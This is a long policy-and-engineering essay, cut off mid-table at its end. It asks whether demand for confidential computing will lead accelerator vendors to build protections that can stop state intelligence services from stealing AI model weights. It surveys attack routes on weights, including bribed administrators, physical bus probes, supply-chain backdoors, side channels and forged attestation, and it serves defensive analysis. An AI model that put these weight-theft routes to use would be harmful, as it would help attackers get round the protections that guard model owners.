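# Whether commercial demand will lead chip vendors to build state-grade security

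## What state-grade security asks of a chip

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. The companies that train the most capable models run them on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation. Many of these accelerators are in data centres owned by other companies, often Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that keep data secret while a chip is processing it. Cloud customers increasingly pay for it because it lets them rent a machine without trusting the people who run it.

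State-grade security means protection that holds against an attacker such as a foreign intelligence service. To steal the weights, such a service can break in over the network as ordinary criminals do, but it can also bribe a technician, attach a probe to a circuit board, or tamper with the chips before they reach the building. Whether demand for confidential computing gives chip vendors enough reason to build this protection depends partly on what it requires, which is much more than encrypted memory.

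Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American policy research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models by now. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

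### Why the weights have to be decrypted

Encrypting the weights file on disk and on the network is routine, but protecting the weights is harder when the model runs. To answer a prompt, the accelerator turns the user's input into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, and this arithmetic needs the unencrypted values. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, judged it too immature for models of this size. So while a model is in service, a readable copy of its weights sits in some machine's memory.

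On an ordinary server, several layers of software can read the memory that holds a model's weights. The blogger elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, lists the operating system, the hypervisor (the program that divides one server among several customers) and the cloud provider's administrative tools. Anyone who controls one of these can copy the weights.

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, takes that power away. It is an isolated part of the machine, and the hardware blocks everything outside it, including the core of the operating system, from accessing its memory. The TEE also switches off the breakpoints, traces and counters that engineers normally use to watch a program run. Through a process called attestation, it can prove to someone far away what it is and what it is running. Without attestation, the model's owner would have to take the cloud provider's word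 that the TEE existed.

### From boot to the decryption key

In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic lay out, the weights reach the TEE roughly like this:

1. During manufacture, the vendor burns a secret key into the chip. This key is the chip's identity.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of the boot code, the operating system and the program that will run the model. Engineers call this measured boot.
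3. The program inside the TEE fetches the encrypted weights from ordinary storage. Other people may be able to copy this file too, but without the decryption key it is useless to them.
4. The program creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a document that contains the fingerprints and the fresh public key.
5. A key management service, which holds the decryption key for the weights, checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those the model's owner has approved. If they match, it encrypts the decryption key with the fresh public key and sends it back.
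6. Only the TEE has the private half of the pair, so only the program inside can open the message, decrypt the weights and start answering prompts.

Attestation depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. An attacker who extracts the key from a genuine chip can sign a false attestation on a machine with no TEE, and the key service will send the decryption key to that machine. A program's fingerprint identifies it but doesn't show that it is secure. If the approved program has a bug that leaks weights, its attestation will still be valid. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the parties to be able to audit the source code, rebuild the program themselves, and check that the result matches the copy in use.

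Attackers can also target the key service. Using the cloud provider's own is convenient, but an intruder who takes over the model owner's administrator account could then edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without compromising the TEE.

These protections were first developed for CPUs, the general-purpose processors that host an accelerator. In an AI server, the CPU mostly coordinates the work while the accelerator does the heavy computation, so the protection has to cover the accelerator too. An accelerator with native support has its own TEE. It takes in encrypted weights, decrypts them internally and encrypts its output. An accelerator without native support has to become an extension of the CPU's TEE. In the white paper's version of this arrangement, data crosses between the two chips unencrypted, an approach Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "not airtight".

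### Five levels of attacker

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. For each class, it defined a security level that sets out what a system needs to stop attackers in that class.

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 |
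| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in their standard operations | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public | Years | $1 billion |

SL3 includes insiders because their access makes up for their smaller budgets. A top cyber power can run more than a hundred SL4 operations a year, whereas SL5 covers the handful it cares about most. The budgets probably understate the threat. States reuse their tools and infrastructure, so one more attack costs them far less than the full price of developing it.

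A level describes a whole organisation, including its guards, hiring and networks, and the chip is only one part of that. The upper levels are much less settled than the table suggests. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed completely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an SL5 operation. RAND describes the levels as a rough calibration rather than a standard, so there is no SL5 test that a vendor could pass and advertise.

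### What SL4 and SL5 require of the hardware

On confidential computing the same experts agreed overwhelmingly. RAND includes it in SL4 "when available" and attaches conditions:

- The TEE has to withstand physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights has to originate inside the TEE and stay there.
- The TEE may run only code that somebody has specified in advance, audited and signed, and that code must output nothing except the model's response. It must have no way to output the weights or the key.

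Only the chip's maker can meet the physical condition, which is the one vendors exclude from their promises. The condition on keys rules out the convenient option of a cloud key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret it as requiring a key service inside the TEE itself. They say this is hard to build on some current products because they lack persistent storage or a reliable source of secret random numbers. Whoever runs the model is mainly responsible for writing and auditing the code, but the chip must be able to refuse to run anything unsigned.

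At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. It wants a physical cap on how much data can leave the protected machines, for example 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is about 1.6 kilobytes a second, which is very little for a commercial service, and the experts argued heatedly over whether such caps are workable. RAND also wants an audit of the source code behind all the hardware in use. It names GPUs (the type of accelerator that Nvidia and AMD sell) and network cards as a particularly large gap, which buyers can't close unless vendors open their code.

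RAND allows two ways of storing weights at SL5. The first is a completely isolated network, which suits training and research but cannot serve customers. The second is a hardware security module built for AI, which did not exist in 2024. Certificate authorities use conventional modules, which are hardened boxes, to store the secret keys that internet security depends on. The AI version would hold both the weights and their keys inside a tamperproof enclosure. Its circuits, as well as its signed software, would restrict it to inference and limited fine-tuning. Engineers would have to prove mathematically that the critical components behave as specified. Computing time could not vary with the values of the weights, since an attacker could learn about them from timing. Hardware from an outside supplier would need continuous vetting and a recommendation from a highly trusted source such as the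 national security community. RAND concluded that SL5 was not achievable at the time.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, is trying to turn this into something engineers can order. It brings together AI labs, data-centre operators, chip providers and government representatives. In the talk *Security*, its co-lead, Thiergart (2025), informally estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and left open whether a lab could still serve a model under SL5. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group expects that by default the industry will not reach SL5 before AI systems start to automate AI research.

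*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's draft standard of March 2026, aims at 2028 or 2029 and is more specific about the chip. It requires the accelerator to have its own identity and key store, to control what the host computer may read without the host being able to override it, and to encrypt the links to neighbouring accelerators. Tamper protection has to cover every place where data sits unencrypted, which means the compute cores and the accelerator's memory as well as the small security processor. This last requirement looks like the most demanding, because the weights are spread across the cores and memory during use.

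The draft also addresses an attack that signed code alone does not stop, in which a compromised host combines individually permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. Firmware could check the order of operations, as the 2024 research design Ascend-CC does. Or the lab could merge its operations into a few larger blocks and verify those, which needs no help from the vendor but complicates the lab's own work. Thiergart and colleagues find that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are on sale and succeed its H100 generation, memory isolation and code checks still depend on a TEE in the CPU. They warn that a buyer has to ask for such features years ahead, before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory.

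The customer in this draft differs from RAND's, which matters for any argument from demand. RAND imagined special devices that could serve the public from hostile surroundings. Thiergart and colleagues imagine ordinary accelerators with better security, on a network with no outside connection, in a building that meets the US rules for rooms holding intelligence secrets. Their main case is a lab that is close to automating its own research and gains more from using a model internally than from selling access to it. Only a few such labs exist. A lab that controls this kind of building can rely on its walls and guards, while one that rents space in someone else's needs more security from the chip.

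### Four attackers

A state agency will combine methods, but the protections differ so much that it helps to separate attackers by what they can reach.

A remote intruder starts with only a network connection, but may gain control of the host's operating system or hypervisor by exploiting a good enough software flaw.

A malicious cloud administrator has that control from the start, as part of the job. This threat is realistic. RAND estimated that a bribery attempt at an average technology company has a 60 to 80 percent chance of success if it is a standard operation by a leading state agency, and a chance above 80 percent if it is a top-priority one. Confidential computing is designed on the assumption that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE. If the TEE works as intended, it should keep out both the administrator and the remote intruder.

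A person with physical access may be a technician, a burglar, or an officer of the country where the building stands. They can tap the wires between processor and memory, swap a component or open the chip's package, and access rules do not stop a probe. The same employee may be both an administrator and a technician, so the two cases are distinguished by the means of attack.

An attacker in the supply chain can alter the chip's design, its firmware or the tools that build the software before the machine arrives. Thiergart and colleagues point out that a backdoor added during manufacture can bypass every other mechanism. Attestation doesn't detect it, because the altered chip carries a genuine key. They ask chip providers to guard the whole process from design to delivery, and ask buyers to test a sample of chips to check that the host is locked out, that attestation works and that the chip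 rejects unsigned firmware. These tests are more likely to catch a missing security feature than a hidden backdoor.

The evidence is weaker for the later items on this list. RAND's experts gave similar estimates for attacks over the network, but their estimates for physical and supply-chain attacks varied widely, so vendors have no agreed measure of the physical threat.

### Who makes the chips and who buys them

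Nvidia is the central vendor. Its H100, the first GPU to support confidential computing, shipped with the feature in July 2023. AMD sells the competing Instinct accelerators and also makes server CPUs. Intel matters here mainly for its host processors, which offer SGX to isolate single applications and TDX to isolate whole virtual machines (Intel, 2026). The hyperscalers, the few largest cloud companies, include Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which also design their own accelerators (Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia, and Microsoft's Maia). In early 2026, elsiejang1 found public documentation of a TEE on the accelerator itself only for Nvidia's GPUs.

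The AI labs buy from several of these companies at once. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and since November 2025 it has had partnerships with all three big clouds. OpenAI, long dependent on Nvidia, announced deals with AMD and the chip designer Broadcom in October 2025. If the same weights run on all of these chips, they are only as safe as the least secure chip or building that holds them, as elsiejang1 observes.

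Hyperscalers buy Nvidia's chips in bulk, design rivals to them, and employ the administrators whom a TEE is supposed to shut out. A lab that rents an Nvidia GPU from Amazon can trust Nvidia's chip without trusting Amazon. If it rented a Trainium, which Amazon designs, it would have to trust Amazon's chip to protect it from Amazon's own administrators.

Businesses that send their data to someone else's machines are a much larger group of buyers than the labs and cloud providers. Banks use confidential computing to look for fraud across each other's records, and hospitals use it to pool patient data for research. The TEE that protects a patient's file can also protect a model's weights, but a hospital that wants to satisfy privacy rules has little reason to pay for a chip that can withstand a hundred intelligence officers working for a year.

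## What buyers ask for and what vendors have built in response

Nvidia began research on confidential computing for GPUs because one customer asked for it. elsiejang1 heard this in October 2025 at a workshop of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology. The research was about six years old by then, so the request dates from around 2019. The research led to the H100's confidential computing protection, which became generally available in 2024.

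The blog post doesn't name the customer or the attacker the customer was worried about, and a remark at a workshop is weak evidence of how a company makes decisions. Still, the dates are consistent with the SL5 Task Force's warning that buyers have to ask years before a design goes to the factory. They also suggest that a vendor can start with a single buyer, if that buyer is important enough and others are likely to want the same thing. Nvidia had reason to expect wider demand in 2019, because Arm had introduced a TEE for CPUs in 2004, Intel in 2015 and AMD in 2017, and anyone who moved work from a protected CPU to a GPU lost that protection.

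### Nvidia: from one GPU to a whole rack

On the H100, part of Nvidia's Hopper generation, the protected unit was a single GPU, which is too small for the largest models. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, and those GPUs exchange intermediate results for every token they produce. If the links between them carry readable data, that data is protected only inside each chip. Hopper also could not run large-scale training confidentially.

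Nvidia announced the next generation, Blackwell, in March 2024. It encrypts traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection between GPUs. In July 2026 Nvidia described protection across up to eight GPUs in its HGX B200 and B300 servers. The Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia presented in January 2026, extends protection to a full rack. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every connection among the rack's 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs and is the first platform to do so at that scale.

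On its product page, Nvidia promises convenience, saying that customers get up to 98 percent of the speed of an unprotected system and can move a model into the protected environment without changing their code. From one generation to the next, the main change in Nvidia's public descriptions is that the protection covers more hardware, in line with the growing size of the models customers run. The wider coverage also adds some security, because tapping the links between GPUs yields much less once the data on them is encrypted, whatever Nvidia's reason for encrypting it.

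Nvidia's newest offer, Confidential Bare Metal, is for labs that develop frontier AI models. It launched on 21 October 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). "Bare metal" means that the customer gets a whole physical server, without the provider's hypervisor underneath. Labs can run sensitive work on dedicated servers owned by a cloud company, another business or a "neocloud", one of the newer firms that mostly rent out AI chips. Under Nvidia's terms, the lab operates and verifies the environment, and the owner of the infrastructure stays outside the trusted boundary. For ordinary businesses, the same product line includes confidential virtual machines and containers, which fit the way they already run software.

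Labs want more computing power than any one cloud can supply, but a lab that distrusts a small provider in another country will not put its best model there. If confidential computing removes that objection, the provider can buy more GPUs from Nvidia. This gives Nvidia a commercial reason to protect model weights as well as customers' data. That reason lasts as long as labs believe the protection is good enough, whether or not it would stop an intelligence service.

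### Google: from "not yet" to the TPU 8tx

At the October 2025 workshop, a Google representative told elsiejang1 that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing on the accelerator, although two blog posts elsiejang1 had read suggested they did. The representative said that more demand might put the feature on the roadmap, and that Google Cloud already rented out Nvidia GPUs that had it. A cloud company that designs its own chips can meet such requests with a competitor's chip, which weakens the pressure on its own designers to add the feature.

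In May 2024 Google's own AI lab, Google DeepMind, published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the precautions it would take as its models became more dangerous. The framework's highest security level, roughly RAND's SL5, included "TPUs with confidential compute capabilities". Seventeen months later the representative still described the feature as something demand might bring. DeepMind had listed it for a level it did not yet need, so this was more a hope than a firm request. Still, the listing had not visibly changed the chip team's roadmap, even though the lab and the chip team share an owner.

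Google announced the TPU 8tx on 9 November 2026. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the system as built for "regulated enterprises and governments" that run advanced models alongside their most sensitive data. *Google launches two new TPUs for long-context AI and hardware-level data security* (Williams, 2026) gives banks, insurers and health services as examples. *Google Adds Two TPU Systems for Sensitive Data and Large AI Workloads* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Google was responding to customers' requests for protection during processing.

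The 8tx is a new system built around an existing chip, the TPU 8t, which Google introduced in April 2026 for large-scale training. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* lists two changes: Google replaced the host processor, its own Axion CPU, with AMD's fifth-generation EPYC, and connected the chips through a lower-latency network called Boardfly.

The AMD processor is central to the protection. As TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* relays AMD's account, it works in this order:

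1. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) creates a protected virtual machine on the host CPU and encrypts its memory.
2. Before a TPU may join, the system checks the TPU's identity and security configuration.
3. A TPU that passes gets direct access to the virtual machine's protected memory.
4. Prompts, weights and intermediate data stay encrypted in the host's memory and on the way to the TPU. While the TPU computes, hardware isolation keeps others out.

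The fourth step matters most for weights. AMD claims encryption for the host's memory and the connection, but only isolation while the TPU is running, when the weights sit in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside the processor. Google's description, that data and weights remain "protected and isolated even while in active use", is compatible with unencrypted HBM. Even if the HBM is unencrypted, Google would not be behind Nvidia's first attempt, the H100, which controls access to its memory but does not encrypt it. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) describes the 8tx as having a secure enclave built into the hardware, which could refer to protections of very different strengths.

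TechRadar noted that key security details were still unpublished. A customer worried about physical theft would want to know whether the HBM is encrypted, how much of the protection would survive a compromise of the AMD processor, and which attacks Google considers in scope. Google has also not published full specifications, prices or shipping dates, according to Tom's Hardware, and Google Cloud lists the 8tx as "coming soon". However, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026) quotes AMD as saying that its processors were "now powering" the system's host infrastructure. According to Google's documentation in mid-November, customers still could not attach TPUs to its confidential virtual machines. ServeTheHome, a hardware publication that TechRadar cites, linked the choice of processor to a qualification schedule in 2027.

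Google has not said why it chose an outside company's CPU. TechRadar guesses that Google trusts what it has already examined. All of the confidential virtual machines that Google supports run on AMD's or Intel's technology, and none run on Axion. AMD says Google's security experts have reviewed the firmware in its security processor in depth. AMD also supplied the encryption for Google's first Confidential VMs in 2020. If the guess is right, a trusted security design takes years to build, and even a company of Google's size would rather use another company's than build its own.

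Google probably met this demand within thirteen months by combining an existing chip with a different host, not by designing new silicon. The 8tx uses the 8t's silicon, and Google presented the 8t only six months after the workshop, by which time the design must have been finished for a while. Any circuits that let the chip join a protected environment were therefore most likely in place, or at least planned, when the representative spoke. Google says its modular approach lets it deliver specialised systems in months instead of years. Changing the host would not meet state-grade requirements such as tamper protection around the HBM, which would have to go into the chip and its package.

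Google has a further reason to care about confidential computing now that some customers can install TPUs in their own data centres. While TPUs stayed in Google's own buildings, its guards could do part of the job of keeping people away from sensitive data. Vahdat (2026) noted the change in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, and counted nearly 100 TPU customers, including frontier labs and trading firms. Selected customers will be able to install the 8tx on their own premises. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, argued that confidential computing lowers the risk of physical operators reaching sensitive data, even in buildings that belong to someone else.

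### Apple: stronger security without new chips

Apple has asked for more than the standard product more publicly than any other buyer. It introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run AI requests too demanding for a phone, and promised that nobody, including Apple, could see users' data. At first the service ran only on Apple-designed chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026 Apple extended it to Google Cloud, using Nvidia GPUs to run new models built with Google.

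Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, list the hardware, all of which already existed: Intel CPUs with TDX, Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and Google's Titan chip, which checks that each server starts with the right firmware. Nvidia presented the deal as a sign of a wider shift towards confidential AI, which is a fair reading of its commercial importance. But Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* shows that the company did not think these parts were enough by themselves.

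Apple treats every layer of its own service as something it has to trust, including the host's operating system, which the usual argument for confidential computing says a customer can ignore because the hardware locks it out. Someone with privileged access to the host might still learn something through a side channel, such as timing, power use or patterns of access. Apple therefore subjects every layer, from the firmware through both operating systems to the application, to public inspection and a ban on privileged access. Google and Apple wrote an open-source version of the host software so that it could be inspected.

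Apple guards against supply-chain tampering by keeping a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. The ledger is append-only and cryptographically verifiable, so an attacker can't secretly add a machine. Software attestation for components that could leak user data if compromised must rely on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the part of a chip that holds its identity and that all later checks depend on. A thief would therefore need keys from two vendors to forge an attestation. These measures help less if someone altered a chip before Apple recorded it, because the ledger would list the altered chip like any other.

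Apple also assumes its own software will have bugs. A separate process handles incoming network data first, so a flaw there exposes little else. The inference software restarts often, which limits how long an intruder can stay inside. The attested keys are kept in another confidential virtual machine that takes no outside input. Apple publishes the software for researchers to examine, and its devices connect only to versions Apple has signed. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer of 2026.

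Few customers have Apple's bargaining power, and Apple used it to obtain a special host system, a hardware ledger and a great deal of engineering by Google. None of the companies involved reported a new chip or a change to an existing one. Where the hardware fell short, Apple paid for software and procedures around it, which could be ready within a product cycle. The deal is a weaker sign of demand for more secure chips than its size suggests, because Apple, a sophisticated buyer, knew about weaknesses in the vendors' products and bought them anyway.

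### What each kind of buyer fears

**Regulated firms** fear leaking customer data and facing regulatory action as a result. They want to satisfy an auditor, preferably without rewriting their software. Nvidia says confidential computing does not certify a workload by itself, so it is one piece of evidence among several. Once the auditor is satisfied, a bank or hospital has little use for a chip with stronger security.

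Apple belongs to a smaller group of **consumer platforms**, which sell privacy to people who will never read an attestation report. Meta has announced a comparable service called Private Processing for WhatsApp, and Google has announced one called Private AI Compute. These companies face public embarrassment if a researcher breaks their privacy promise, and Apple invites researchers to try, so they have a stronger reason than a bank to care about unlikely attacks. However, each secret they protect is one person's request, which is in the machine only briefly, and Apple's design keeps nothing after the answer. Model weights stay in memory for as long as the model is in service, so an attacker has far more time to reach them.

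For **sovereign customers**, meaning governments and companies bound by national data rules, the threat is often the foreign provider and the laws it must obey. Nvidia's *What Is Confidential Computing?* groups "sovereign AI" with healthcare and finance and offers all three guaranteed protection against the model provider, the infrastructure operator and privileged insiders. Many sovereign customers want the machines in their own buildings. Google now offers its Gemini models for use on customers' premises, in a version that Nvidia announced in April 2026 as a preview on Blackwell GPUs.

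When a ministry runs Gemini on its own premises, it can lock Google out of its data, but Google then has to worry about its model weights, which are in a building it does not control. IT-Online reported that Nvidia's technology hides the customer's prompts from view and protects the model from unauthorised access and leaks. Other model owners have taken the same approach. Nvidia lists a project by the server maker Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI, and another in which the voice-AI company Deepgram and the security firm Fortanix keep model weights encrypted during use on a customer's premises.

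This may be the most promising source of commercial demand for physical protection. The model's owner has to protect it from a customer who has the machine, tools and unlimited time. A government customer may also have an intelligence service. American policy could enlarge this market, since the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promotes exporting the "full AI technology stack" to allied countries. elsiejang1 points out that local employees or state actors could threaten the models there. However, a customer who has signed a contract and wants next year's model has good reasons not to steal this year's, and a vendor may judge that contracts will provide most of the protection.

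**AI laboratories** are the only buyers whose published requests come near state-grade security. In a May 2024 blog post, *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, OpenAI listed trusted computing for accelerators first and asked for protection to extend "beyond the CPU host and into AI accelerators themselves". It treated physical security separately, as a job for data centres. The 2025 white paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) covered the design in more detail and favoured a trusted execution environment (TEE) inside the accelerator.

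Google DeepMind has revised its framework since 2024. The 2025 versions recommend a RAND security level for each dangerous capability but do not specify which hardware should provide that security. The older wording, "TPUs with confidential compute capabilities", is more useful to a chip designer because it names a feature to build, whereas "SL4" describes the kind of attacker to defend against.

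None of the three documents commits its lab to buy the more secure chip, to pay extra for it, or to refuse a chip without it. Labs short of computing power have mostly taken whatever chips they could get, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have added suppliers whose accelerators offered weaker protection than Nvidia's. Labs may well have demanded more in private negotiations. Confidential Bare Metal looks like a product of such negotiations, though it too protects against the infrastructure provider, which banks and ministries also worry about. Vendors have responded where labs and ordinary businesses want the same thing, but they have so far announced nothing comparable for what only the labs want, such as tamper protection around the accelerator's memory.

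### How many organisations use it

In December 2025 the Confidential Computing Consortium published a survey of more than 600 IT leaders in 15 industries, which it had commissioned from the market researcher IDC. The Consortium reported that 75 percent of organisations were adopting confidential computing, but only 18 percent used it in production. The other 57 percent were piloting or testing it.

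The consortium's members include Intel, AMD, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, which all sell the technology and so had an interest in reporting high adoption. Counting pilots as adoption helped raise the figure, though a pilot can be a few engineers renting a server for a month. The survey also asked about confidential computing in general, much of which runs on CPUs alone. An insurer that protects a database this way counts as an adopter but doesn't add to demand for secure accelerators.

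Gartner, another research firm, forecast in October 2025 that by 2029 confidential computing will protect more than 75 percent of operations run on untrusted infrastructure. This figure is easy to confuse with IDC's 75 percent.

Neither number shows how many buyers want protection from a state rather than from a cloud administrator. What companies have built is better evidence of demand. Google is unlikely to have assembled the 8tx for customers who were only experimenting, and Apple put a service for its own users on Nvidia's version. Both cases suggest that demand for the ordinary product is real and growing.

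### Caliptra: writing the specification together

Large cloud companies can also influence chips by agreeing on a component and asking every supplier to include it. The main example is Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, which is a small block of circuitry that a vendor builds into a larger chip such as a CPU, GPU or network card. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, where data-centre operators share hardware designs.

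Caliptra starts before the rest of the chip. It holds a secret unique to that chip and takes a fingerprint of the first firmware before the firmware runs. It then derives a key from the secret and the fingerprint, so altered firmware produces a different key. Each later layer of software goes through a similar step. When a customer asks for attestation, the signature depends on every layer, and a chip that started with the wrong firmware cannot produce the signature the customer expects.

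Cloud companies wanted Caliptra because they buy chips from many suppliers, and each supplier used to have its own root of trust that outsiders could not inspect. Anyone can read Caliptra's design, which meets RAND's demand for an audit of the code behind the hardware, though only for this one block. The companies also share the cost of developing the block and finding mistakes in it, and including it does not put a vendor at a disadvantage against rivals that also include it. The second version added digital signatures designed to withstand quantum computers, a threat that few commercial customers would have paid any single vendor to address.

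So joint specification can produce more security than an individual buyer would order. But Caliptra covers only identity and startup. It does not encrypt memory or separate one customer's work from another's, and an accelerator can contain it without having a TEE. The sponsors also did not have to agree on anything that would slow down a model or take up much of the chip. Encrypted HBM or a tamperproof package would be harder to agree on, particularly among companies that compete on speed.

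### Support by accelerator

Accelerators still differ widely in their protections. Nvidia has a TEE on the GPU itself, while AMD's Instinct GPUs and, by AMD's account, the TPU 8tx depend on a protected virtual machine on the host CPU. For Instinct, AMD uses a technique it calls SEV-TIO, which checks the accelerator's identity and encrypts its connection to the CPU. This closes one gap in the fallback design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic described, in which data crossed that connection unencrypted. However, a successful attack on the CPU can still undo the protection, and researchers have demonstrated attacks on AMD's SEV.

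Amazon relies on Nitro, its system for isolating customers from one another and from Amazon's own staff. Nitro can prove that approved software is running before the weights' owner releases the key. Nitro does not encrypt the memory of Amazon's Trainium chips, at least according to the public documents that elsiejang1 surveyed in early 2026. Customers who want a TEE on the accelerator can rent Nvidia GPUs from Amazon instead. Microsoft also offers Nvidia's confidential GPUs on its Azure cloud, and elsiejang1's survey has no entry for Microsoft's Maia chip.

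| Accelerator | Where the protection sits | What it covers | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper | On the GPU | One GPU | On sale since 2023 | elsiejang1 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | On the GPU | Up to eight GPUs, with encrypted links | On sale | Nvidia |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | On the GPUs and CPUs | A rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Announced January 2026 | VentureBeat |
| AMD Instinct | In the host CPU, extended to the GPU | The CPU's virtual machine and the link to the GPU | Possible with SEV-TIO | elsiejang1 |
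| Google TPU 8tx | In the AMD host CPU, extended to the TPU | Host memory and links encrypted; TPU isolated in use | Announced November 2026, "coming soon" | TechRadar |
| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | Root of trust and secure boot on the chip | Startup and debugging; no memory encryption documented | On sale | elsiejang1 |
| Amazon Trainium | In the Nitro system around the chip | Isolation and attestation; no memory encryption documented | On sale | elsiejang1 |
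| Microsoft Maia | Unclear | Unclear | No entry in the survey | elsiejang1 |

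## Which attackers the shipped protections leave out

A confidential computing product comes with a threat model, in which the vendor lists the attacks it tries to stop. If researchers break the product with an attack that isn't on the list, the vendor can reply that the product works as intended, rather than treat the attack as revealing a flaw to fix. Nvidia, AMD and Intel all try to stop a malicious cloud administrator, but none promises to stop a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine. RAND requires that protection from SL4 upwards.

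### The threat models side by side

For the H100, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service, which stops a machine from working but steals nothing. The attacks in scope are software attacks, "basic physical attacks", attacks on the cryptography, a forced return to older software, and the replay of old data. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) repeats both lists unchanged, although the protection covered more hardware by then.

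Both white papers explain "basic" with an example: a device inserted into the PCIe link between CPU and GPU, or into the DDR bus between the CPU and its memory, should not be able to leak data or code. Neither paper defines "sophisticated".

AMD has widened the range of attackers that its protections cover. Its first version of SEV, in 2016, encrypted a virtual machine's memory, and a 2017 update added encryption for the processor's registers. For both versions, AMD assumed that the hypervisor might have bugs but wasn't malicious. In its white paper on the next version, SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) assumed the attacker that cloud customers worry about most, a malicious hypervisor, possibly working with malicious firmware, drivers and plug-in devices.

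**Remote intruders** are in scope if they come through the host, but AMD treats the customer's virtual machine as fully trusted and expects it to protect itself. An intruder who exploits a bug in the program that runs the model is inside the TEE and can read whatever that program can read. RAND's condition about audited code is aimed at this problem.

These designs mainly defend against **malicious administrators**. SEV-SNP keeps a table that records the owner of each four-kilobyte page of memory. When software tries to write to a page, the processor checks the table and blocks the write unless the software owns the page, so a hypervisor cannot corrupt a customer's data or restore an old copy. Nvidia's GPUs close the remote-management and debugging channels that would expose a customer's data, and switch off the performance counters.

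Side channels are a partial exception. AMD excludes several kinds, including the tracking of a program's memory accesses through the processor's caches. It argues that such tracking usually reveals which program is running, while the customer's real secret is the data. The argument is reasonable for many databases, and a channel that leaks a few bits at a time would take a very long time to copy a terabyte of weights. But the key that decrypts those weights may be only 32 bytes long, so it could leak much sooner.

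AMD has continued to exclude software side channels. When researchers showed that a malicious hypervisor could still observe them, AMD said in its *SNPeek* notice that the techniques were known, documented and out of scope. It gave the same answer in its *TDXRay* notice, which responded to a study of Intel's TDX. In both notices, AMD advises developers to write code whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on secrets. AMD therefore counts an administrator as an attacker but excludes some of the methods an administrator could use.

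The shipped protections also sometimes fail against attackers within their scope. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack that gives a malicious cloud host full access to memory that SEV-SNP should protect. The attack can forge attestation reports, needs no physical access, and worked every time in the researchers' tests.

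The shipped protections are least consistent against **people with physical access**. AMD says its encryption can block cold-boot attacks, in which someone removes the memory chips and analyses them elsewhere. But AMD excludes attacks that tamper with memory while the machine is running, because they are "very complex and require a significant level of local access and resources".

**Supply-chain attackers** do not appear by name in Nvidia's lists, but Nvidia does protect against some tampering during shipping. Each GPU has a unique key burned into it, Nvidia destroys its copies of the private key, and the chip runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. AMD does not trust plug-in devices, so its threat model includes a doctored network card. But both companies ask customers to trust the chip's design and manufacture.

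### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University produced WireTap and TEE.fail, and a group led from KU Leuven produced Battering RAM. All three require an attacker to fit a device inside the server and control its software. A cloud employee could have the access to do both, as could a customer with the machine on its own premises.

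| Attack | Processors affected | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
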